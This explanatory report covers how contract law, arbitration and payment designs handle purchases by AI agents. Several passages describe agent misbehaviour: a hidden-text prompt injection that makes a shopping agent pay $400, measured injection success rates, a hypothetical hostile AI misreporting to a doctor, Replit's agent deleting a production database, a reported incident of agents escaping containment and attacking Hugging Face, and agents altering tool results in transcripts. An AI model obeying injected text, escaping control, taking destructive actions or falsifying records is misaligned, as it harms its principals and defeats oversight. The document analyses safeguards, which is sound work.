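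He does not claim that an agreement to use an AI judge is worthless. Two people may agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin, and that agreement may bind them as a contract. A loser who refuses to pay has broken a promise, but a court cannot confirm the coin toss as an arbitral award, because it isn't one.

Imre Szalai, a law professor, disagrees. He argues that the merchants who campaigned for the Act wanted quick and cheap ways to settle disputes, and that it is flexible enough to cover any method the parties choose. Dimitrios Ioannidis similarly finds nothing in federal law that prohibits AI arbitrators. David Horton agrees with Evans that the Act covers only decisions by people, but he concludes that this leaves each state free to decide whether to allow machines to arbitrate. The California Senate voted in January 2026 to bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative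 AI. Horton told Bloomberg Government that a complete ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with the federal Act unless the Supreme Court first held that the Act rules out automated decisions.

Evans's strongest argument is the one from the wording of the Act, because it would hold however good the models became. His assertion that AI systems only simulate judgement is less secure, and unnecessary to his conclusion. His inference from *Hall Street* is also open to challenge, since that case was about how courts review awards, not who may make them. And some of the grounds for review could apply to the people behind a model, since a company that secretly trained its system to favour a client would be corrupt in the ordinary sense.

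The AAA avoids the problem by having a person issue every award. Evans accepts this as long as the arbitrator has the evidence, the expertise and the time to disagree with the draft, and takes responsibility for the result. If institutional pressure makes disagreement rare, he would no longer count the award as the arbitrator's own.

His argument matters less when the judge also controls the money. Suppose the buyer and supplier lock 60 in a smart contract that pays whichever of them a language model favours. The winner receives the 60 within minutes, without needing a court to confirm the decision. The loser has to go to court and find a legal ground for getting the money back, such as mistake or a breach of the agreement. A court can refuse to enforce an ordinary award if the judge was tricked, but with the smart contract the winner may have spent the money before anyone notices the trick.

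## What the law holds an AI agent's principal to

In most of the United States, a statute drafted in 1999 binds people to the purchases their AI agents make, with a few exceptions. It applies even though these people have usually not promised the sellers that they will accept what the agent does, unlike two people who agree to let a language model settle their dispute.

### An American rule from 1999

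The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without a person's review. Its examples are a bookshop's website and a carmaker's computer that reorders parts, but the definition is broad enough to include a language model that shops.

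Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or looked at the terms. Contract law normally requires an intention to make a deal, and according to the drafters' official comments, that intention comes from the programming and use of the machine.

Under Section 9, an order belongs to a person if it was "the act of the person". According to the comments, this includes the acts of the person's electronic agent, which they regard as a tool. If a carmaker's computer orders 500 brake discs because stock is low, the carmaker has ordered them. The carmaker can still try to prove that somebody forged the order or broke into its system.

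The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also recognises contracts formed by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". TinyFish's *The Load Bearing Word*, an essay from an AI company, notes that Congress never explained what makes an action attributable. The omission hardly mattered while programs did only what somebody had specified. The drafters of 1999 foresaw programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (October 2025) noted that courts had yet to apply the ordinary law of agency to autonomous AI.

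### Who can take back a mistake

Section 10 lets some people escape a mistaken order. Suppose Nora types 1,000 instead of 100 on a seller's website, which accepts the order without asking her to confirm it. She can avoid the order if she does three things once she learns of the error:

1. She promptly tells the seller about the error and that she did not intend to be bound.
2. She returns the goods, or destroys them if the seller asks her to.
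3. She does not use the goods or benefit from them in any other way.

The seller cannot take this right away in its terms, but it can prevent the right from arising by showing Nora a screen that asks her to confirm 1,000 items. She also loses the right if the goods change in value before she can return them, so it would not cover most purchases of cryptocurrency.

This rule protects a person who makes an error while dealing with somebody else's machine, but it does not cover a buyer whose own agent makes the error. The law firm Proskauer gives the example of a user who asks an agent for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and gets 101 two-packs. Under the official comments, such a failure is a system error governed by the general law of mistake, unless the buyer and seller had agreed on a security procedure. If only one of them followed the agreed procedure, that party can avoid the effect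 of an error that the other would have caught by following it too.

Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, read section 10 more generously. They tell companies that provide shopping agents that customers may reverse an agent's mistake if they had no chance to prevent or correct it. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* takes a similar view. The section's wording counts against this reading, because the error must be one "made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". The reading works better if the agent belongs to the company that provides it and the customer made a mistake in instructing it. But the customer would then be trying to cancel an order with a shop whose own machine did nothing wrong. Their advice to show customers each purchase before it goes through makes sense on either reading.

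### Chatbots that promised money

Companies have also tried to disown what their software told people. The best-known attempt failed in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the airline issuing their ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt booked flights at full price and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

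Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

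The ruling is well known but narrow. Rivers based it on negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong, so he did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract for Air Canada. The airline also failed to produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so he did not have to decide whether they would have protected it.

In January 2026, a Chinese court ruled for the company that developed a chatbot. A man named Liang had asked the chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it promised him compensation if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan. Sixth Tone reports that the court rejected his claim because the AI had no legal status of its own and its developer had not authorised it to express intent on the company's behalf. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the chatbot had promised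 100,000 yuan, and the judgment is final because neither side appealed.

Neither decision treated the chatbot as a legal person, so legal personhood cannot explain the different results. Air Canada had offered its chatbot to customers as a source of information about its fares. But few people would think a developer had authorised a general chatbot to pay 100,000 yuan for a wrong answer about a university.

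### Unexpected actions in the UN model law

In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, an automated system's action is attributed to the person identified by the parties' agreed procedure, or otherwise to the person who used the system for that purpose. That person cannot disown the action merely because it was unexpected.

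Under Article 8, the other party may not rely on such an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. Suppose a village bakery's agent orders 40 tonnes of flour instead of 40 kilograms. A mill that has supplied the bakery for years should realise that something is wrong, so it cannot enforce the order. A new supplier that knows nothing about the bakery has a better chance of enforcing it. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in the guide published with the model law that the rule covers programming errors, interference by outsiders, and AI systems that work as designed but still surprise their users.

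Some of those who prepared the model law thought existing law was enough and that a special rule might interfere with it. Article 8 is therefore optional for countries, and parties can agree not to apply it. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin objects that reasonableness is an uncertain standard, especially since "the unexpected is to be expected of AI". It cites a study in which agents shopping for a phone went well over the buyer's budget about 10% of the time, and closer to 20% when the budget was in the middle range. Newer agents may keep to budgets better, but a buyer using the agents in the study could reasonably have expected some overspending, and so might have failed the first condition. As agents become more reliable, users will find it easier to show that a failure was unexpected.

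The drafters also considered a rule on how to establish what a party knew when a program acted for it, but they left that question to the courts. It was the question that divided the judges in *Quoine v B2C2*.

### Whether a malfunction should be an excuse

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would hold the people who design and use AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care. Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended, and because software has no intentions, people might escape those rules by letting software act for them. They argue that legal rules sometimes depend on a person's actual state of mind in order to protect human freedom, for example so that fear of lawsuits does not silence speakers, and that a program has no such freedom to protect. A principal should not get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with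 a program, and cannot get out of a contract by claiming not to have known what the program was doing.

A memorandum to the drafters of the 1999 Act had proposed a rule more lenient to users. According to TinyFish, it would have treated an agent's operations as the user's acts but allowed defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The best argument for such defences is that a buyer who set a limit of $100 never agreed to pay $400. The argument for undoing exploits is similar.

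But a seller usually cannot see the buyer's limit or the agent's malfunction. Suppose an honest shop makes $10 on each sale and loses $30 in shipping and restocking whenever a buyer cancels. If buyers cancel 10% of their agents' purchases, the shop's average profit drops to

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = $6.

At 25% it is zero, and the shop has no reason to sell to agents. A defence based on an agent's unpredictable operation would also protect people who choose the least predictable agents. In *Agentic...Zombies?*, the law professor David Hoffman warns that if "my agent did it" became a good defence, companies would use agents more aggressively and disclaim more of what the agents did.

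A principal's defences are much stronger when the seller knows that something is wrong. A human assistant with a $100 limit normally cannot commit an employer to paying $400 if the seller knows about the limit. If principals are to have the same duties for AI agents as for human ones, as Ayres and Balkin want, they should in fairness have this defence too.

Some scholars would bind the principal through a promise instead. Gilbert + Tobin describe one theory under which anyone who sets up an AI to make contracts is offering to accept whatever terms it agrees to. That promise would be very broad. A user once persuaded a car dealer's chatbot to accept $1 for a new car, and under this theory the dealer would need some other ground, such as mistake, to avoid the sale. James Toomey, whose article Hoffman was answering, by contrast sees no reason to enforce an exchange of offers between two language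 models unless people had actually agreed to be bound by the result. Hoffman replies that most disputes will fall between these positions, because the principal authorised the agent but not the particular deal.

### An agent tricked by hidden text

Suppose Nora tells her agent to buy a coffee grinder for at most $100. One seller offers a grinder that costs $90 elsewhere. The seller has written on the page, in white letters on a white background, that the buyer has already approved a price of $400. A person would not notice the text, but the agent reads it and pays $400.

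Under the American Act, a contract exists although Nora never saw it, and the order is attributed to her because her agent placed it. She made no typing error, so on the official reading of section 10 she has to rely on the law of mistake. According to Stern and Greenwood, she must show that she was wrong about a basic assumption, that the mistake mattered and hurt her, and that she did not bear the risk of it. She must also show either that the seller knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or that enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. A seller that wrote the text in order to cause the mistake can hardly deny knowing about it. The seller might argue that Nora accepted the risk by using an agent that is easy to fool, but a court would probably give that argument little weight because the seller fooled the agent.

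Nora could also claim fraud. The hidden text was false, and unlike the false data in the Peraire-Bueno brothers' signature, it changed what its recipient did. If the text had read only "pay $400", it would have been an instruction rather than a false statement, and mistake would be the safer claim.

A tribunal that followed *Moffatt* could hold the seller responsible for everything on its page, including text meant for machines, and award Nora the $310 she overpaid. It would first have to accept that she relied on the page through her agent. Under the UN model law, article 7 attributes the purchase to her, but article 8 stops the seller from enforcing it. Ayres and Balkin would not let her plead ignorance, but their argument is consistent with her pleading the seller's fraud.

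The rules differ more when the seller is innocent. Suppose the maker of a $400 grinder hides the text in a customer review on an honest shop's page, and the agent buys the grinder at its usual price.

| Rule | The seller hid the text | An outsider hid it and the shop is honest |
|---|---|---|
| American Act, official comments | Nora can escape through mistake or fraud | Nora probably has to pay |
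| American Act, wider reading of section 10 | Nora can return the unused grinder if she had no chance to correct the order | Nora can return it on the same conditions |
| *Moffatt* | The seller owes her $310 | The shop is liable only if it was careless about its page |
| UN model law with article 8 | The seller cannot enforce the purchase | Nora has to pay |
| Ayres and Balkin | Ignorance is no excuse, but fraud may be | Nora has to pay, and may have a claim against a careless provider |
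| Defence of hijacking | Nora does not have to pay | Nora does not have to pay, and the shop bears the cost |

A claim against the agent's provider may be worth little. Proskauer found that early providers used their terms to disclaim responsibility for what their products did and to ask users to cover claims arising from the products' use. If Nora paid by card, she could dispute the charge, and the shop would have to show that she had authorised it. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that merchants had no accepted way to prove this when an agent had started the payment.

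### Disputes by the thousand

Nora's $310 will not pay for a lawyer, but the money lost when the same failure is repeated across thousands of purchases will. Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, and Hoffman argued in a 2026 paper that the legal infrastructure for such cases is missing. The association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarises their prediction that judges and regulators will use doctrines not designed for AI agents, with costly, fragmented and unpredictable results. McCormack and Hoffman want the companies that build agents to settle the rules and supporting institutions beforehand. The association sells dispute resolution, so it would benefit if companies followed this advice.

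Hoffman gives four examples from the paper. In one, a company's purchasing agent makes 12,000 purchases over a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause that makes the company cover some of its suppliers' losses. In another, agents accept terms that break consumer protection law, and each sale adds to the penalties. In a third, two agents negotiate changes to published terms and leave several conflicting records of what they agreed. In the last, one failed purchase involves the buyer, the seller, the model's developer, the payment company and several others, who all blame each other.

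The 1999 Act settles part of this by making the 12,000 purchases the company's own. It does not settle which of several records is the contract, or what happens if the company carries on as usual on Monday. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) reports Hoffman's observation that courts have historically adapted old doctrines to new technologies one case at a time. Under the doctrine of ratification, a principal who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised deal adopts the whole deal, including terms the principal never read. The company's staff may have accepted the goods and paid the invoices by the time its lawyers find the clause. The company could argue that it did not know about the clause, but a court may not accept this if the company deliberately avoided finding out.

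## When to make an AI agent's output final

Since the law will often hold a company to whatever its agent buys, the company's best protection is what it arranges before the agent starts. Suppose a factory's agent reads a specification and decides that a $40,000 part meets it, an example from de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, a proposal for checking agents' deals before the money becomes final. The factory can choose among three arrangements:

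- **Final at once:** the agent orders the part and the seller can keep the money immediately.
- **Final after a window:** the agent orders the part, but for a fixed time, such as three days, the factory can challenge the order and may get its money back.
- **Advisory:** the agent recommends the part, and nothing happens until a person approves.

This choice is necessary even when payments are secure and sellers are honest. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan point out that a seller can deliver exactly what the agent ordered and the buyer can still lose, because the agent ordered the wrong thing.

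### How much to leave to the agent

Economists have studied a similar choice since Bengt Holmström modelled it in the 1970s and 1980s. Anesi and Seidmann (2011) summarise his model in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*. The right decision, t, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the agent knows it. The agent prefers t + b, where b is its bias. The principal's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and t. The principal cannot pay the agent to behave differently, but can limit which decisions it may take.

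If the agent's bias b is below ½, the best rule lets the agent choose anything up to 1 − b. The principal's average loss is then b² − 4b³/3, compared with 1/12 for a principal who ignores the agent and always picks the midpoint. If b is ½ or more, the agent's knowledge no longer makes up for its bias, and the principal should pick the midpoint.

For example, suppose the right amount to spend on a part could be from $0 to $100. An agent that tends to overspend by $10 should have a limit of $90, and one that tends to overspend by $30 should have a limit of $70. Political scientists call this the ally principle: the closer an agent's aims are to the principal's, the more freedom it should have.

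The agent's freedom should also depend on how much more information it has than the factory. If the factory already knows that the right amount is between $40 and $60, a bias of $10 is half the range, so the factory should spend $50. When the factory knew much less, the right limit for the same agent was $90.

The ally principle has exceptions. Anesi and Seidmann show that when only a few situations are possible, a slightly more biased agent may need a different set of options rather than a smaller one. Jo (2010) notes in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* that the principle can also fail when agents differ in ability or information. For example, an agent that shares its owner's preferences but misreads specifications may need to be given less freedom than a competent agent biased toward expensive brands.

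Competence can therefore make up for a difference in aims, but only for some tasks. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that delegating every task requires nearly perfect alignment, so it makes sense to choose an arrangement separately for each kind of deal. People may also misjudge how closely an agent's aims match their own. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) presents a model in which people who project their own preferences onto an AI are more likely to delegate to it. Comparing the agent's past choices with what its owner would have chosen is a better guide.

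In Holmström's model the principal knows the bias, but in *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) the AI may be either helpful or hostile. Suppose a doctor knows that a risky treatment works for 40% of patients, and gains 1 for each patient treated correctly and loses 1 for each treated wrongly. Without more information, the doctor treats nobody and has an average score of 0. The AI sees a trait that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the treatment works for everyone in the smaller group and nobody in the larger one. A helpful AI reports this, and the doctor's average score is 0.4. A hostile AI could report that the treatment works for two thirds of the larger group and nobody else. The doctor would then treat the whole larger group, all wrongly, and score −0.6. The false report still implies that the treatment works for 40% of all patients, so checking it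 against the known total would not expose it.

Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting the share of cases that the AI can influence. If only a quarter of patients need treatment and the AI can single out only 1% of them, it can cause at most that 1% to be treated wrongly, though a helpful AI can then do little good. A company that cannot tell whether its agent is helpful can similarly limit how much the agent may buy without approval.

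### When a challenge window is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a deal is wrong, L the loss if it is, s the share of that loss a challenge recovers, and w the cost of having a window, including delay and worse terms from sellers. A deal that is final at once costs pL on average in errors. With a window, the cost is w + p(1 − s)L. The window is therefore worthwhile if

w < p·L·s.

Suppose p is 0.5%, s is 0.8 and a mistake loses the whole price. A window then saves an average of $0.80 on a $200 purchase and $160 on the $40,000 part, but only if somebody checks the order in time. Five minutes of a person's time at $60 an hour costs $5, so the $200 purchase should be final at once. Half an hour checking the part costs $30. If the seller also charges 10% annual interest for the three-day wait, that adds about $33. The total of $63 is well below $160, so the part should have a window.

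A window is more worthwhile for larger deals here because part of its cost is fixed. If w were a percentage of the price, the size of the deal wouldn't matter, and a window would be worthwhile only if it cost less than p·s, or 0.4%. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026), a draft design for refundable purchases by agents, gives an example with a fee of 1.5%, or $7.69 on a sale of $512.40. If the seller passed this on, p would have to be at least 1.9% to justify it. The fee also pays for protection against sellers who fail to deliver, so p should include their failures, which makes that threshold easier to meet. The design also caps the fee on any one purchase.

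Approval in advance is better when little can be recovered afterwards. In 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. A three-day window doesn't help with a deletion unless somebody has a backup, but a person asked to approve the command could have refused. If approval costs a per deal and catches a share c of errors, it is worthwhile when a < p·L·c, however small s is.

### Attackers choose which deals go wrong

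Using 0.5% for every purchase assumes that errors are accidents, equally likely in small and large purchases. But a seller who hides instructions on a web page will try harder when there is more to gain. Suppose this raises p to 5% for the $40,000 part, and the attacker moves the money quickly enough to reduce s to 0.2. The window now saves an average of 0.05 × 40,000 × 0.2 = $400, more than before, but the average unrecovered loss rises from $40 to $1,600, which makes approval in advance much more attractive.

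Text from outsiders can manipulate an AI agent into sending money or private information to an attacker. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) tested two small language models against such attacks using AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded in 266 of the test's 949 combinations of tasks and attacks against one model, and in 161 against the other. Payment checks may not catch a manipulated agent, because it pays with its owner's genuine credentials. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) call this problem "misuse under valid authorization" in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents.

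Agents also make mistakes when nobody attacks them. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues had the same models handle airline and retail customers under written policies that required, for example, getting confirmation before changing an order. One model broke a policy in 123 of 164 runs and the other in 151 of 163. Not every breach would cost money, and stronger models may do much better. A larger model broke policy in 8 of 60 runs, though on office tasks rather than customer service. Still, these rates are so far above 0.5% that a company should measure p for its own agent and kind of deals.

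### Copies of one model can fail together

The rule also treats each deal separately. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 purchases of $200 in a month, and each has a 0.5% chance of being a total loss. If the errors are independent, the company loses about $10,000 that month and will almost never lose more than $16,000. Now suppose all the agents are copies of one flawed model, and in one month out of 200 something triggers the flaw in every purchase. The average monthly loss is still $10,000, but in the bad month the company loses $2 million.

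Copies of an agent are likely to share errors because they have the same training and often the same instructions. A seller who finds hidden text that fools one copy can use it on the rest. Agents can also misbehave together. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped containment and carried out a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident did not involve shopping, and it does not show how often copies would make the same bad purchase.

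A cap on total exposure works without such a figure. If the company allows at most $50,000 in purchases that nobody has checked, the shared flaw can cost no more than $50,000 before anyone has a chance to notice it. The cap has to count each deal as soon as an agent offers it. Mohammadkhani and colleagues give the example of a seller with $90,000 of possible refunds under a cap of $100,000. If a hundred buyers ask for $1,000 quotes at the same moment, each quote passes the check, and the total can reach $190,000. Their design therefore reserves room under the cap when it issues each quote and releases it if the buyer does not go ahead.

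### Reviewers who approve without looking

Approval protects the principal only if the reviewer examines the deal. At an error rate of 0.5%, checking a $200 purchase prevents an average loss of at most $1. Five minutes of a reviewer's time costs more than that, so skimming such requests is sensible. But the same reviewer may then also skim a request for a $40,000 part.

Jo models a related problem in government offices. A subordinate makes a decision, and the boss can change it, but doing so takes effort. The boss accepts any decision that is not bad enough to justify the effort, and a subordinate who knows this takes as much as the boss will tolerate. If querying a purchase takes a reviewer $30 worth of effort, a seller who overcharges by $29 can expect to get away with it every time.

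The number of requests makes this worse. An agent that makes 1,000 purchases a day would need 83 hours of review a day at five minutes each. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of such systems. Approval records will not reveal the problem, since a careless approval looks the same as a careful one. A company can check for it by occasionally inserting a request it knows is wrong and seeing whether anyone rejects it.

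Even a careful reviewer needs records that the agent cannot change. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined agents' transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues report that in about 7% of these transcripts, agents had altered the results their tools returned. If a person approves a purchase based on the agent's own summary, the summary may not match the actual purchase.

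### What existing payment designs make final

Companies and researchers have built or proposed several ways to pay through agents. They differ in how long a payment can be undone and in who covers the loss when something goes wrong.

| Design | What becomes final, and when | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| x402, "exact" payment | The payment, as soon as it goes through | The buyer, unless the seller volunteers a refund |
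| Escrow with capture and refund | The seller's right to the money, once the refund period ends | The seller for refunds its rules allow, with the operator as a backstop; otherwise the buyer |
| Agentic Risk Standard | The agent's fee after evaluation; money it needs for the task may leave earlier | The agent's provider and an underwriter for covered failures; the user without cover |
| Verifiable agent insurance | The agent's action as usual; only compensation waits for a verdict | The provider up to a fixed sum, then the user |

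**x402** is named after the web response "402 Payment Required". When an agent asks for something, such as a piece of data, the site replies with a price, and the agent signs a payment and receives the data in the same exchange. Under the "exact" option, nobody can reverse the payment. This suits a purchase of a few cents, for which a reversal window would cost more than it saved, but a buyer who receives worthless data has no built-in way to get the money back.

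**Escrow** holds the buyer's payment before the seller receives it. The Commerce Payments Protocol, which Coinbase and Shopify introduced in 2025, first locks the buyer's money in a smart contract. An operator then either captures it for the seller or returns it to the buyer. If the operator does neither by a deadline, the buyer can reclaim the money without anyone's help. After capture, a refund is still possible for a limited time.

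Mohammadkhani and colleagues, who work for a payments company, build on this protocol but have not yet measured how their design performs. In their design, the better the evidence, the shorter the challenge window. A blockchain can verify that a digital asset has arrived, so that sale needs no window. The window might be 24 hours for a shipped order with a recorded receipt and 72 hours for a service that only the seller confirms. For freelance work, the money is held until the buyer accepts the work or an arbiter rules.

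These windows mainly deal with sellers who do not deliver. If the factory's agent orders the wrong part and the seller ships it, any refund depends on the seller's own returns policy. The factory should therefore treat s as close to zero for such mistakes unless the policy is generous, and ask a person to approve the order.

The Agentic Risk Standard covers tasks in which the agent needs the user's money before anyone can judge the result. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a user who wants an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The agent's $2 fee stays in escrow until an evaluator approves the result. An underwriter charges the user a $0.20 premium and requires the agent's provider to put up $1 as collateral. If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, the provider can lose the collateral, and the underwriter reimburses the user up to an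 agreed limit. If the provider refuses to put up collateral, the user can go ahead anyway but then bears the whole loss.

In a simulation of 5,000 jobs, cover reduced users' losses by 61% when premiums equaled the underwriter's expected payouts. When premiums were twice as high, fewer users bought cover and the reduction was 24%. These figures do not count premiums as losses, so they overstate how much users gained. The underwriter also ended with a deficit at the lower premium. This was due to chance, since its expected profit was zero, but an underwriter with no margin will often lose money. A larger concern is that the simulation treated each failure as independent. A flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day, and the underwriter might be unable to pay them all.

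**Verifiable agent insurance** compensates the user without reversing what the agent did. It can cover losses that ordinary contracts don't. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limit liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a limit, a customer who pays $100 a month could recover at most $1,200 for a mistake that loses $40,000.

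In their design, a provider makes a precise promise, for example that an email agent will write only to listed addresses, and locks a deposit in a smart contract. Software records what the agent does and stores cryptographic fingerprints of the records, so later changes are detectable. A user who believes the agent broke the promise can post a bond and file a challenge. The provider then has three days to give the records to an independent verifier, or it loses the challenge. The payout is fixed in advance. In one example, each payout is 0.1 ether from a reserve of 1 ether, so after ten payouts the next user would have to wait for the provider to add money.

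The system detected violations in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% when agents kept better records of what users had authorised. Most of those runs were AgentDojo attacks, where the researchers could write a rule against a specific attack, such as a ban on sending a particular phishing link. With ordinary records, the system caught fewer than a fifth of the violations in customer service.

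The system also raised false alarms in 7.4% of clean runs when agents kept the better records. If one run in 200 contained a violation, the system would find four of the five violations in 1,000 runs and wrongly flag about 74 clean runs. If users filed a claim for every flagged run, about 95% of the payouts would go to people whose agent had done nothing wrong. Providers would need narrower promises or a much lower false alarm rate to afford large payouts.

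### Agents that nobody can sue

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, argues that agents need firm commitments because a court cannot fine or imprison a program, and a program has no social standing to lose. One agent can therefore trust another only if the deal enforces itself. In Xu's example, one agent hires another to perform a calculation. The first locks the payment in a smart contract, the second submits a mathematical proof that it did the work, and the contract checks the proof and pays. Neither side can back out, which is also why the supplier in the earlier example invested.

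Most agents today act for a person or company that can be sued, which weakens this argument. It is strongest for payments too small to justify a lawsuit, between parties who may not know whom the other side's agent represents. It also works best when a program can check the result. A smart contract can verify a calculation but not whether a $40,000 part suits the factory. If the buyer's agent orders the wrong part, an unconditional promise to pay protects the seller and leaves the buyer with the loss.

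Xu also objects that human approval creates an "impossible bottleneck" when agents make huge numbers of payments. This is right if a person has to approve each payment. With the earlier figures, a window on a payment of a tenth of a cent would save $0.000004. But an agent that makes a million such payments a day spends $1,000, and a person can check that total once a day. Each payment can be final immediately while a program enforces a daily limit.

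Speed is a bigger problem when agents build on each other's deals. Suppose the factory's agent orders the part, a second company's agent books a machine to install it, and a third company's agent sells the machine's output, all within a minute. If the factory cancels the part on the third day, the other two companies have deals that no longer make sense. They could add cancellation windows of their own, but then everybody waits. Reid and colleagues warn that failures between organisations can fall outside any one organisation's controls, and here the factory cannot cancel the other companies' deals. Automated reviewers could check the first order within seconds, before the others rely on it, but a reviewer that runs on the same model as the buyer may well make the same mistake.
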